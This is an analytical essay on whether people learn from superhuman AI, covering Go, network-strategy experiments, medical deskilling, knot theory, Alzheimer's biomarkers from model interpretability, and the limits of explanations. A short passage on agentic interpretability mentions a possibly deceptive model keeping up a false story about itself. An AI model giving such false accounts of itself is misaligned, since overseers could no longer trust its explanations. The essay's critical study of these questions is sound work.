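One famous move says little about how well people play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, therefore analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking up to the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality of the player's decision is then

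100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

For example, if KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's gives 51%, the player scores 97. After allowing for differences between players, Shin and colleagues found that the quality of moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and rose sharply soon after.

They also measured each game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move at which its sequence of moves differed from every earlier game in the records. A game that first differed at move 10 scored 50. Scores tend to fall over time, because games take longer to differ from all earlier ones as the records grow, but scores jumped after 2016.

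Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to try new moves, which in turn improved their decisions. Their regression only modestly supports this. Before AI, a game's first new move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. After AI, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left new moves about 0.09 points worse. Since only about one move in 60 is a game's first new one, these moves directly account for roughly 3% of the average improvement. New moves may also have helped players choose well later in the game, but the regression doesn't test this, and Shin and colleagues leave the causal question open.

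### Moves alone, and moves with evaluations

Players gained access to AI in two stages. From March 2016 they could study the moves in AlphaGo's published games, but not the program itself. In October 2017 developers released Leela Zero, an open-source program, and tools built on such programs soon followed. These tools show several candidate moves, with the chance of winning and the predicted continuation after each. Players can also enter a move of their own to see how much it lowers their chance of winning and what the program would play in response.

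Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players from 2014 to March 2020. They measured the gap between the win rate after Leela Zero's choice of move and the win rate after the player's. In the first 50 moves of a game, this gap hardly changed while players had only AlphaGo's moves, but it shrank markedly once they had the open programs.

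Players doing military service formed a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and players in the army had little time for Go and no powerful computer. After the open programs appeared, players outside the army reduced their gap by 0.28 percentage points more than those in it (standard error 0.09). In the AlphaGo period, the difference was 0.08 points (standard error 0.13). Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals improved only once they could observe the AI's reasoning.

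This conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. The two estimates differ by 0.20 points, which is only roughly 1.2 standard errors if we treat them as independent, although they share some data. The comparison could easily have missed a small benefit from AlphaGo's moves alone.

The tools display something closer to feedback than to reasoning. A player learns that her move lowered her chance of winning from 54% to 49%, and she can follow the continuation to see what went wrong, but the program gives no reason that she could apply to another position. Such feedback may also help people who make decisions jointly with AI. Anyone who runs the program can get this feedback without studying its neural network.

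### Practice, memory and cheating

Players had only a limited collection of AlphaGo's games to study, but they could use the open program Leela Zero to analyse any position, including those from their own defeats. They had also had more time to absorb the new ideas. Neither Go study separates the effect of the program's evaluations from the effect of unlimited practice against a superhuman opponent.

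Ordinary practice is a less likely cause, since earlier professionals also trained hard but the quality of their decisions hardly rose in 66 years. Players in the army missed both practice and access to AI, which could have made the comparison misleading. But Shin and colleagues found no significant effect of service on the gap among players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory.

It is harder to rule out that players memorised the programs' best moves. In 2023 Shin and colleagues tested several predictions of this theory. About 40% of the moves in their data matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved after 2016. Players' replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games no longer matched any recorded game by move 21.

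These results rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which players recite whole openings from KataGo. But a good move memorised from another program would count as different from KataGo's whenever the two programs disagreed. Go players also memorise joseki, standard sequences for one corner of the board, which they can use even if the rest of the board is new. Silver says in the same interview that top players now study the joseki of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. The 2020 study found no clear improvement between moves 51 and 140, which suggests that players learned more about openings than about judging positions in general, though the middle of the game may also just be harder to improve.

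Some players cheated. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used an AI program during an online match. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points, against 2.35 in her other 51 matches. Cheating may have raised the figures for 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic moved matches online, but it can hardly explain improvements that began earlier.

### A machine's strategy passed from person to person

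Unlike the Go studies, experiments can control what people see. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people tried to collect points by making ten moves through a network of nodes. Each move was worth between −50 and 400 points. The best moves became available only after at least three losses, so someone who always took the largest immediate reward could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. Someone who accepted three losses first could earn up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

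The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the task by trial and error. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated the moves, tried the same network themselves and received feedback. They did this on four networks, then solved four new ones on their own for the next generation to watch. Nobody explained the strategy to them or told them which players were machines.

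Before the experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues registered four predictions: people in populations that began with machines would score higher overall, they would still do so in the last generation, the first generation to learn from machines would already benefit, and people in these populations would more often describe the counterintuitive strategy in writing. The results supported all four. The advantage was 405 points in the first generation of learners and 229 in the last.

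In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, the strategy survived in every generation. It died out in the other six after at least one person had learned it. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. The researchers classified populations by their top performers, so the strategy counted as surviving even if each generation had only one successful player.

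In the populations with machines, about 30% to 50% of people in each generation of learners wrote that they had deliberately accepted losses. They could not have copied this from earlier players' descriptions, because the researchers did not pass those on, so some people worked out a general rule from a few demonstrations and put it into words. Others may have used the rule without mentioning it, or never learned it.

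Watching was enough for people to learn this strategy, but the conditions were favourable. The rule fits in one sentence, the scores showed which players to copy, and learners could practise immediately. In pilot experiments, people discovered simpler strategies without machines and could not learn or pass on those that needed long, exact sequences of moves, so the researchers chose a task between these extremes. No group received a written explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether one sentence about accepting losses would have preserved the strategy in the six populations that lost it.

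### Advice that includes the answer

Most people use AI for advice rather than to play against it or watch it demonstrate a task. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from such advice while using it to make decisions. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact appeared in three different questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned.

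The researchers measured the change in a person's score from the first question to a later one as a share of the possible improvement. If the score rose from 50% to 60%, the result was (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the score fell, they divided the change by the original score instead.

Separate experiments tested three kinds of AI help. Every participant also answered some questions without AI and afterwards learned whether the answer was right, either with or without a short explanation. The last two columns give these comparisons.

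| Help from the AI | Benefit while helped | Learning | Learning from right/wrong feedback | Learning from feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Same, after the person's own first answer | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions at the time. But when the AI recommended an answer, people learned no more than from hearing whether they were right, even if they had first committed to their own answer. When they received only the explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", they had to use it to work out the answer, and they remembered it better. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this third experiment with new participants and got the same results.

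The study did not randomly assign people to the three kinds of AI help, so the comparison is less direct than it looks in the table. The screen also had arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others. The AI was always right, and the final test came within minutes. People who enjoy thinking hard learned more from explanations alone (0.388) than those who enjoy it less (0.255), so giving explanations alone could widen differences between users.

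The explanations contained facts about food that a nutritionist or a textbook could have supplied. They did not describe how a model had reached its answer, and the "AI" was a simulation with prepared advice. The experiment is therefore evidence for making people work out answers themselves, but it leaves open whether they would learn anything from an explanation of a model.

### Skills after AI assistance

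If people stop working out answers themselves, they might also lose skills they already have. Studies have tested this in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, using software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The marks are recommendations without explanations.

The most worrying result comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They measured how often 19 experienced doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or season might explain part of the fall.

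A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
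| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced doctors' unadjusted final rate was higher than their starting rate, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did a larger share of the examinations in the last period.

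The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI, so they may have paid it little attention and had less reason to come to depend on it. Their odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so the trial does not exclude a moderate loss. The Polish estimate was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

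Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, though doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

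These studies do not establish that AI assistance usually erodes skill, or that explanations would prevent such a loss. To find out, researchers could give some doctors the marks alone and others a hint that requires them to find the polyp themselves, then test both groups without AI. During real examinations, they would need a second check so that no patient was harmed by a missed polyp.

### Language models as teachers

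In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should help people understand them, much as a good teacher finds out what a student already knows and adjusts the lesson. In this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative over a long conversation, keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to improve the user's understanding of the model.

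One hypothetical example extends the grandmaster study to a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. The system might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then name a new concept, set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and answer questions about them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on a cooperative model. They recommend examining a model's internals instead when it might be deceptive or when people need a complete account of its behaviour. They also imagine combining the two approaches by altering a model's activations while questioning it, which would make it harder for the model to keep up a false story.

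Even a cooperative model's explanations may be unfaithful. This matters much more when people are learning about the model itself than when they are learning chess, where a player can test the advice on the board. A fair test would have people predict the model's answers to new questions after either talking with it or spending the same amount of time studying its past answers. Kim and colleagues point out that such tests are difficult to repeat exactly because each person's replies change the model's next response. They suggest using language models in place of people for some of the testing, but this could not show that people had learned anything.

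Two of the same researchers, with Robert Geirhos, had earlier argued that people also need new words for machine concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect a model's notion of a good answer to differ from a person's, so using the word "good" for both hides the difference. Existing words could describe the model's notion, but the description would take a paragraph and be hard to combine with other words.

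Hewitt and colleagues developed a method that adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training on examples of preferred answers adjusts only the new word's numbers. Users can then put the word in an ordinary prompt. One such word controls the length of answers, and another makes them more varied. A third stands for what the model itself treats as a good answer, so people can ask for such answers and look for what those answers have in common.

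These demonstrations show that a model can respond to a new word, but not that a person who reads the resulting answers learns the concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. Researchers could test whether the new word helps people learn the concept by giving two groups the same examples, attaching the word for only one group, and then asking both to pick out new examples. Given the network experiment, they could include a strategy that people can learn just by watching, since a new word might add nothing there.

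## Extracting scientific findings from trained models

A Go player can use a machine's move without knowing why it works. Scientists usually want something more, a statement about the world that other people can test without the machine. Some researchers try to get such statements from predictive models in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict one quantity from others.
2. Find out which inputs or internal features its predictions depend on.
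3. State that dependence as a hypothesis, preferably a formula.
4. Test the hypothesis without the model, by experiment, on new data or with a proof.

Suppose a network predicts how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth from its length, weight and colour. Attribution shows that only length affects the predictions, and a plot suggests that the time grows with the square root of the length. Researchers can then make the string four times as long and check that the swing takes twice as long. Interpretability helps only with working out what the network learned, and even there researchers could instead leave out one input at a time and retrain the model.

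### A pattern in knots

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) applied this procedure to pure mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by calculating invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from hyperbolic geometry, a curved geometry that fits the space around most knots. The team, from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, suspected an undiscovered relation between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

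They generated about 2.7 million knots and trained a small network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. On knots outside its training data it was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never wrong by more than 2. To find out which invariants mattered, the researchers calculated a sensitivity for each input xᵢ:

rᵢ = average over all examples of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

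Here L is the network's error, so rᵢ measures how much the error changes when the input changes slightly. Three inputs stood out, all describing the cusp, the part of the surrounding space close to the knot. The boundary of the cusp is a doughnut-shaped surface that can be cut open and laid flat as a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot and is a positive real number. The other side, μ, runs around the knot and is a complex number, whose real and imaginary parts are the other two inputs. A second network given only these three numbers did as well as the first.

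The mathematicians then combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. In a rectangle, the real part of μ is 0, so the slope is 0. When the team plotted the signature σ against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with 2σ roughly equal to the slope. A linear model using only the slope was also right 78% of the time.

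In *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), the stevedore knot has λ = 3.93 and μ = 0.72 + 1.02i, so its slope is about 1.83. Its signature is 0. A more complicated knot has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i, so its slope is about −18.6. Its signature is −8, and twice the signature, −16, differs from the slope by 2.6.

### The counterexample and the corrected theorem

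The team first conjectured that the size of this gap depends on the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂

Several large datasets supported the conjecture. The mathematicians then deliberately constructed about 36,000 unusual knots from braids, and some of these refuted it.

Adding full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction shows why the conjecture fails. Once there are many twists, each further twist lowers the slope by about 9 but lowers 2σ by only about 8, so after 1,000 twists the two are about 1,000 apart. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of constants makes the conjecture true. A full twist of three strands takes six crossings, and the knots in the team's largest dataset had at most 16 crossings, which left room for no more than two such twists.

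The corrected theorem is

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol / inj³

The injectivity radius, inj, measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot becomes outside the cusp. It is very small for heavily twisted knots, which makes the right-hand side large enough. The proof covers every hyperbolic knot and does not use the network. It shows that some constant c exists but does not give its best value. The largest c required by any knot in the team's data was 0.234, and the team suggests that 0.3 may be enough for all knots.

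A network trained on the first datasets could not have exposed the mistake, because the conjecture was true of nearly every example in them. Davies and colleagues point out that findings from a trained model hold only for the distribution of examples it was trained on. In mathematics, people can at least look for a counterexample and then settle the matter with a proof.

### Whether the mathematicians needed a neural network

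In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis says he thinks machine learning played a small role in the knot result. He lists eleven steps in the project and finds machine learning in only two. Machine learning contributed only the finding that three particular numbers largely predict the signature. People chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have sufficed, because there were only about a dozen inputs and millions of examples.

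Davis did not run the statistics, and a simple linear regression might have worked poorly because the signature depends on λ and μ through a ratio. But twelve candidates form only 220 combinations of three, so the team could have used another black-box method, training a small model on each combination and keeping the best. That would have taken more computing than one attribution and given the same answer.

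In a second case from the 2021 paper, looking at what the network used seems to have added more. This case concerns permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects. For certain pairs of permutations, mathematicians can draw a graph of all the permutations between them and calculate a formula called the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the unlabeled graph alone determines the polynomial. The largest graphs in the study had 362,880 nodes, so nobody could find the pattern by looking at them.

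Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph. They then found the nodes its predictions were most sensitive to and counted the kinds of edges between them. Edges called extremal reflections were more common there than in the graphs as a whole, although the network had never received the labels that identify them. This surprised the mathematicians and led them to a way of splitting each graph into two parts. They proved that a formula gives the polynomial from the parts if the split is the right one. They also conjectured that every split of this type works, which, if true, would settle the old question for permutations. A check of about three million graphs found no exception.

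Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have worked here, because the inputs are enormous and the relation is complex. He still wants to know how many ways of presenting the graphs the team tried without success. That number would show how much searching the network saved them.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

A biological hypothesis has to be tested in experiments and on new patients, and a proof can't replace those tests. In January 2026 Goodfire announced that it had found a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's disease by examining the internals of Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente. Both companies would benefit commercially from a positive result, and all the performance figures come from them.

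The marker concerns cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. Enzymes cut it mostly between the spools, so many fragments are about 167 base pairs (DNA letters) long. DNA also carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes a model with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on a proprietary collection of human DNA sequences with and without these tags. The model's developers, who wrote the preprint, claim that it detects Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy.

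According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Prima Mente trained the Alzheimer's classifier on 81 people from an Oxford study, about half of them with a diagnosis. The classifier first combines Pleiades' activations for the fragments from each selected region of the genome, then combines the regions into one prediction per person. Goodfire examined it in three ways:

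- **Probes.** Probes on the last layer of Pleiades could read off a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its place in the genome less well.
- **Sparse autoencoder and attribution.** Nine sparse features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
- **Geometry.** The activations lay along a U-shaped curve ordered by length. Goodfire argues that the bends in the curve mark biologically important lengths.

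The geometric evidence is the least convincing. Goodfire writes in one place that the curvature is lowest near 167 base pairs and in another that it peaks there. The nine features are more informative because attribution, unlike a probe, measures what the classifier uses. Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate because earlier research had linked it to the disease.

The company then built a classifier without Pleiades that people can read. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate features. It replaced each person's measurements with ranks, so that a feature shows whether fragments in one region are short compared with those in the person's other regions. It repeated feature selection on 100 resamples of the training data and kept the 11 features that were chosen at least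 90 times. It then fitted a logistic regression to these features and tested it on 25 people from a different cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

| Features in the simple classifier | AUC on the second cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
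| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than previously reported markers. The table supports this only weakly. Fragment length scores 0.23 higher than methylation, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. Both estimates come from the same 25 people, so a proper comparison would need each person's scores. The interval for fragment length alone starts just above 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

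The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a dataset of people with Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire takes as a sign that it might distinguish Alzheimer's from Parkinson's. Goodfire may be right, but a classifier can also fail on a new dataset because a laboratory handled the samples differently. Showing that the classifier still detects Alzheimer's in samples from the same laboratory as the Parkinson's samples would rule out that explanation.

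Goodfire calls its contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning that it used the model to choose which signal to investigate first. But fragment length is one of the simplest properties to measure, and cancer researchers already use it. A team without Pleiades could have run the same selection procedure on length, methylation and cell types and produced the same table. Interpretability may have saved time here, but it does not seem to have revealed anything that ordinary statistics could not have found.

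### What was already known about fragment length

Goodfire says it was the first to systematically apply DNA fragment patterns to Alzheimer's. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exploratory study that found abnormal fragmentation in people with the disease. Heuer (2024) reported shorter fragments in two separate cohorts of people with ALS, a related disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

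Not every study has found a difference. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.451). This does not contradict Goodfire's result, because Goodfire's classifier depends on differences between regions, which a single median for the whole sample cannot show. If all of a person's fragments became five base pairs shorter, the ranks of the regions would stay the same, and so would the classifier's output.

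Fragment length also varies for reasons unrelated to the brain. Liu and colleagues report that the type of blood tube, the delay before processing and even a meal can change the measured lengths. Thirty minutes after healthy people had eaten, the share of short fragments rose, and two hours later the trend had reversed. If a clinic drew patients' blood before breakfast and controls' blood after lunch, a classifier could learn to distinguish the groups by whether they had recently eaten, and this shortcut would look like a discovery about Alzheimer's.

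Age is another possible confounder. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, found that fragment sizes change with age. Goodfire says that patients and controls in the training cohort were well matched for age and sex, which reduces this risk. Using ranks also removes any effect that changes every region equally, but not effects that differ between regions. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might track a confounder instead of the disease.

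### What a diagnostic test would still need

A doctor cannot tell from an AUC alone how many positive results are right, because that also depends on how common the disease is. The same is true of a monitor's alerts. Alzheimer's affects about 5–10% of people over 65, according to *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* (Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova, 2025). A test with an AUC of 0.78 might detect 70% of people with the disease and correctly clear 70% of the others. If half the participants in a study had the disease, 70% of the test's positive results would be right, but at a prevalence of 10%, only 21% would be.

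Liu and colleagues therefore ask that studies of fragment patterns report how often positive and negative results are right at a realistic prevalence, whether predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, and whether using the test leads to better decisions. Wide use would require large prospective trials at several centres and regulatory approval. Goodfire calls its work an early proof of concept and says that validation in larger cohorts is under way.

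Even a successful trial would not explain why the disease changes the DNA fragment patterns. The disease might change how cells die, how enzymes cut DNA, or how quickly the body clears the fragments. Liu and colleagues warn researchers not to infer a mechanism from fragment patterns without other kinds of evidence, such as enzyme measurements. A diagnostic test can work well without a known mechanism, but a new treatment would probably depend on one.

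### Protein models and cell models

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews the results. In the model ESM-2, researchers used autoencoders to find features for binding sites, where other molecules attach, and for structural motifs, which are shapes that recur in many proteins. The studies recovered these known concepts, showing that a model can learn them from sequences alone, but did not produce new biology.

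Researchers usually check a feature against what is already known, which favours rediscovery. Suppose a feature is active at 50 positions in a set of proteins, and a database lists 40 of these as binding sites. The researchers conclude that the feature represents binding sites. A feature that represented something unknown would match no entry in the database, and they might set it aside as noise. A discovery could come from the ten unlisted positions, which may be errors or binding sites that nobody has recorded. Researchers can only find out which by testing those proteins in a laboratory.

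Results are more discouraging for models of single cells, which learn from measurements of which genes are active together in a cell. One study cited by Posner and colleagues found that these models' attention patterns, the weights that determine how information passes between genes, reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Two genes may be active together because a third switches both on, so blocking one would not affect the other. Another study found that such models were no better than simpler methods at predicting what happens when scientists alter a gene. This second test is purely behavioural, and it is more useful to a biologist deciding whether to trust a model about causes.

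### Accurate predictions without the law

Posner and colleagues use these cases to argue that interpretability explains "the *model*, not the *world*". A faithful explanation of a model can be a false account of nature if the model predicts well for the wrong reasons.

Planetary orbits show how this can happen. Measure a planet's distance from its star, a, in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and its year, T, in Earth years. If the star is M times as heavy as the Sun, then

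T² = a³ / M

A model trained only on planets of the Sun could learn T² = a³, where T is a planet's orbital period in years and a is its average distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's. This formula leaves out the star's mass, but it would correctly predict the period of any new planet of the Sun. Around a star four times as heavy, a planet at the Earth's distance has a year of six months, but the model would predict twelve. Interpreting the model would reveal exactly what it had learned, but this would be a regularity of one solar system. Newton's law of gravitation covers both stars, as well as falling apples and tides.

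According to Posner and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues (2025) probed models that accurately predicted planets' paths and found that the models had consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. Lemos and colleagues (2022) applied symbolic regression to a network trained on the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. This method searches possible formulas for a simple one that fits, and it produced a formula for the force between two bodies that was equivalent to Newton's.

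The two studies differ in many ways, but much of the contrast probably arises because Lemos and colleagues built two of Newton's laws of motion into their network: force equals mass times acceleration, and two bodies pull on each other equally in opposite directions. The network had to predict movements by calculating a force between each pair of bodies, so there was a force for the search to describe. A general-purpose predictor can predict future positions from past ones without calculating any force.

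Posner and colleagues conclude that scientists cannot simply extract an explanation from a trained model and must encourage the right structure during training. They propose "mechanistic world models", which would store what they learn as reusable mechanisms, but so far this is only a proposed design.

The knot result suggests that their conclusion is too strong. Davies and colleagues extracted something valuable from an ordinary trained network without knowing whether it had calculated the slope internally. The network only had to depend on the right three numbers, because people could work out the rest. So a model that hasn't learned a law may still show which quantities the law involves.

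Attribution also cannot distinguish causes from effects. Posner and colleagues use an old example from the philosophy of science, in which the height of a flagpole can be calculated from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. The shadow's length can be calculated from the height in the same way, but only the height explains the shadow. If a network predicts heights from shadows, a perfectly faithful attribution will identify the shadow as the basis for the prediction. Fragment length in the blood may similarly be an effect of Alzheimer's and not a cause.

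### From a model's mechanism to a claim about the world

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out what researchers have to establish before they can say how a model works. They draw on neuroscience, which has had to make similar inferences about the brain. Their principles amount to five questions:

1. Is the explanation at the right level, for example a single neuron, a feature or a pattern across many neurons?
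2. Does the model use the information, or do its activations merely contain it?
3. What does the component do? Showing that the output changes when someone disturbs it is not enough.
4. How do the components work together?
5. Does the account hold for other inputs, training runs and models?

The choice of measurement affects every result, so researchers have to ask how much of a result comes from their method. For instance, sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations into features in more than one way.

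The third question is easy to overlook. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which immediately stop singing properly when scientists briefly silence a certain brain region, but recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that normally receive signals from it, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Switching off a component of a network can also mislead researchers, because later components sometimes compensate, which makes the missing one look less important than it was.

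Goodfire's attribution addresses the second question but relies on gradients, which only approximate the effect of a change. A more direct test would be to shorten the fragments in the input without changing their methylation and see whether the diagnosis changes. Davies and colleagues partly answered the fifth question by retraining their knot network ten times and finding similar sensitivities.

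Hu and colleagues stress that even good answers to all five questions would produce only a hypothesis about the world. A model may fit its training data by a different process from the one that generated the data. Evidence for the hypothesis has to come from new data, experiments or measurements, obtained without using the model where possible.

Testing a finding in the real world can also make up for a weak interpretation of the model. If the 11 length features detected Alzheimer's in large trials, it would hardly matter to doctors whether Goodfire had described Pleiades correctly. Even a complete and faithful account of Pleiades could not show that the features would work on new patients. Scientists can therefore accept a less faithful explanation than safety auditors can, since a false lead wastes an experiment, while an auditor who relies on a false explanation may approve a dangerous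 model.

### Proofs that people can check without opening the model

The knot network produced numbers, and people had to work out what those numbers were based on before they had anything to prove. A model can also output the finding itself, as in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026. A reader can check a proof in such a manuscript line by line without knowing anything about the model. An error in the model's reasoning matters only if it leaves an error in the proof, so the reader does not need a faithful account of how the model found the proof.

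Software can do some of this checking. If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a small program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the previous ones. People then have to trust the checker, and a mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one, and the checker will still accept a correct proof of it.

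A checked proof gives people good reason to believe a theorem, but they may still not understand why it is true. Mathematicians knew this problem before machine learning. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases, and it gave readers no short reason why four colours suffice.

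Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition". To him, grasping a result intuitively means seeing how it fits with familiar ideas about space, number or motion. A report that a pattern holds in 78% of cases, mostly because of three features, does not provide that. The mathematicians may well have come to understand the slope intuitively, but if so, they did it by working out what the slope means on the surface around the knot.

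People can try to understand a machine's proof as they would a colleague's, by simplifying it, working through examples and dropping an assumption to see which step fails. These methods use only the text of the proof. Examining the model's activations might help show how it selected which approach to try, if its choices follow a strategy that does not appear in the proof. Mathematicians could then learn a method for finding proofs as well as the theorem. Researchers would have to test whether they had learned it much as with the chess concepts, by giving them new problems and comparing their results with those of colleagues who had only read the proofs.

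In the empirical sciences, researchers can seldom verify a model's output from the output alone. If a language model proposed that short DNA fragments indicate Alzheimer's, they would need the same trials as they do for Goodfire's hypothesis. Looking inside a model can help them decide which of many proposals to test first. To measure how much it helps, they could test two lists of hypotheses, one derived from a model's internals and one from the best statistical analysis of the same data, and count how many on each list the experiments support.
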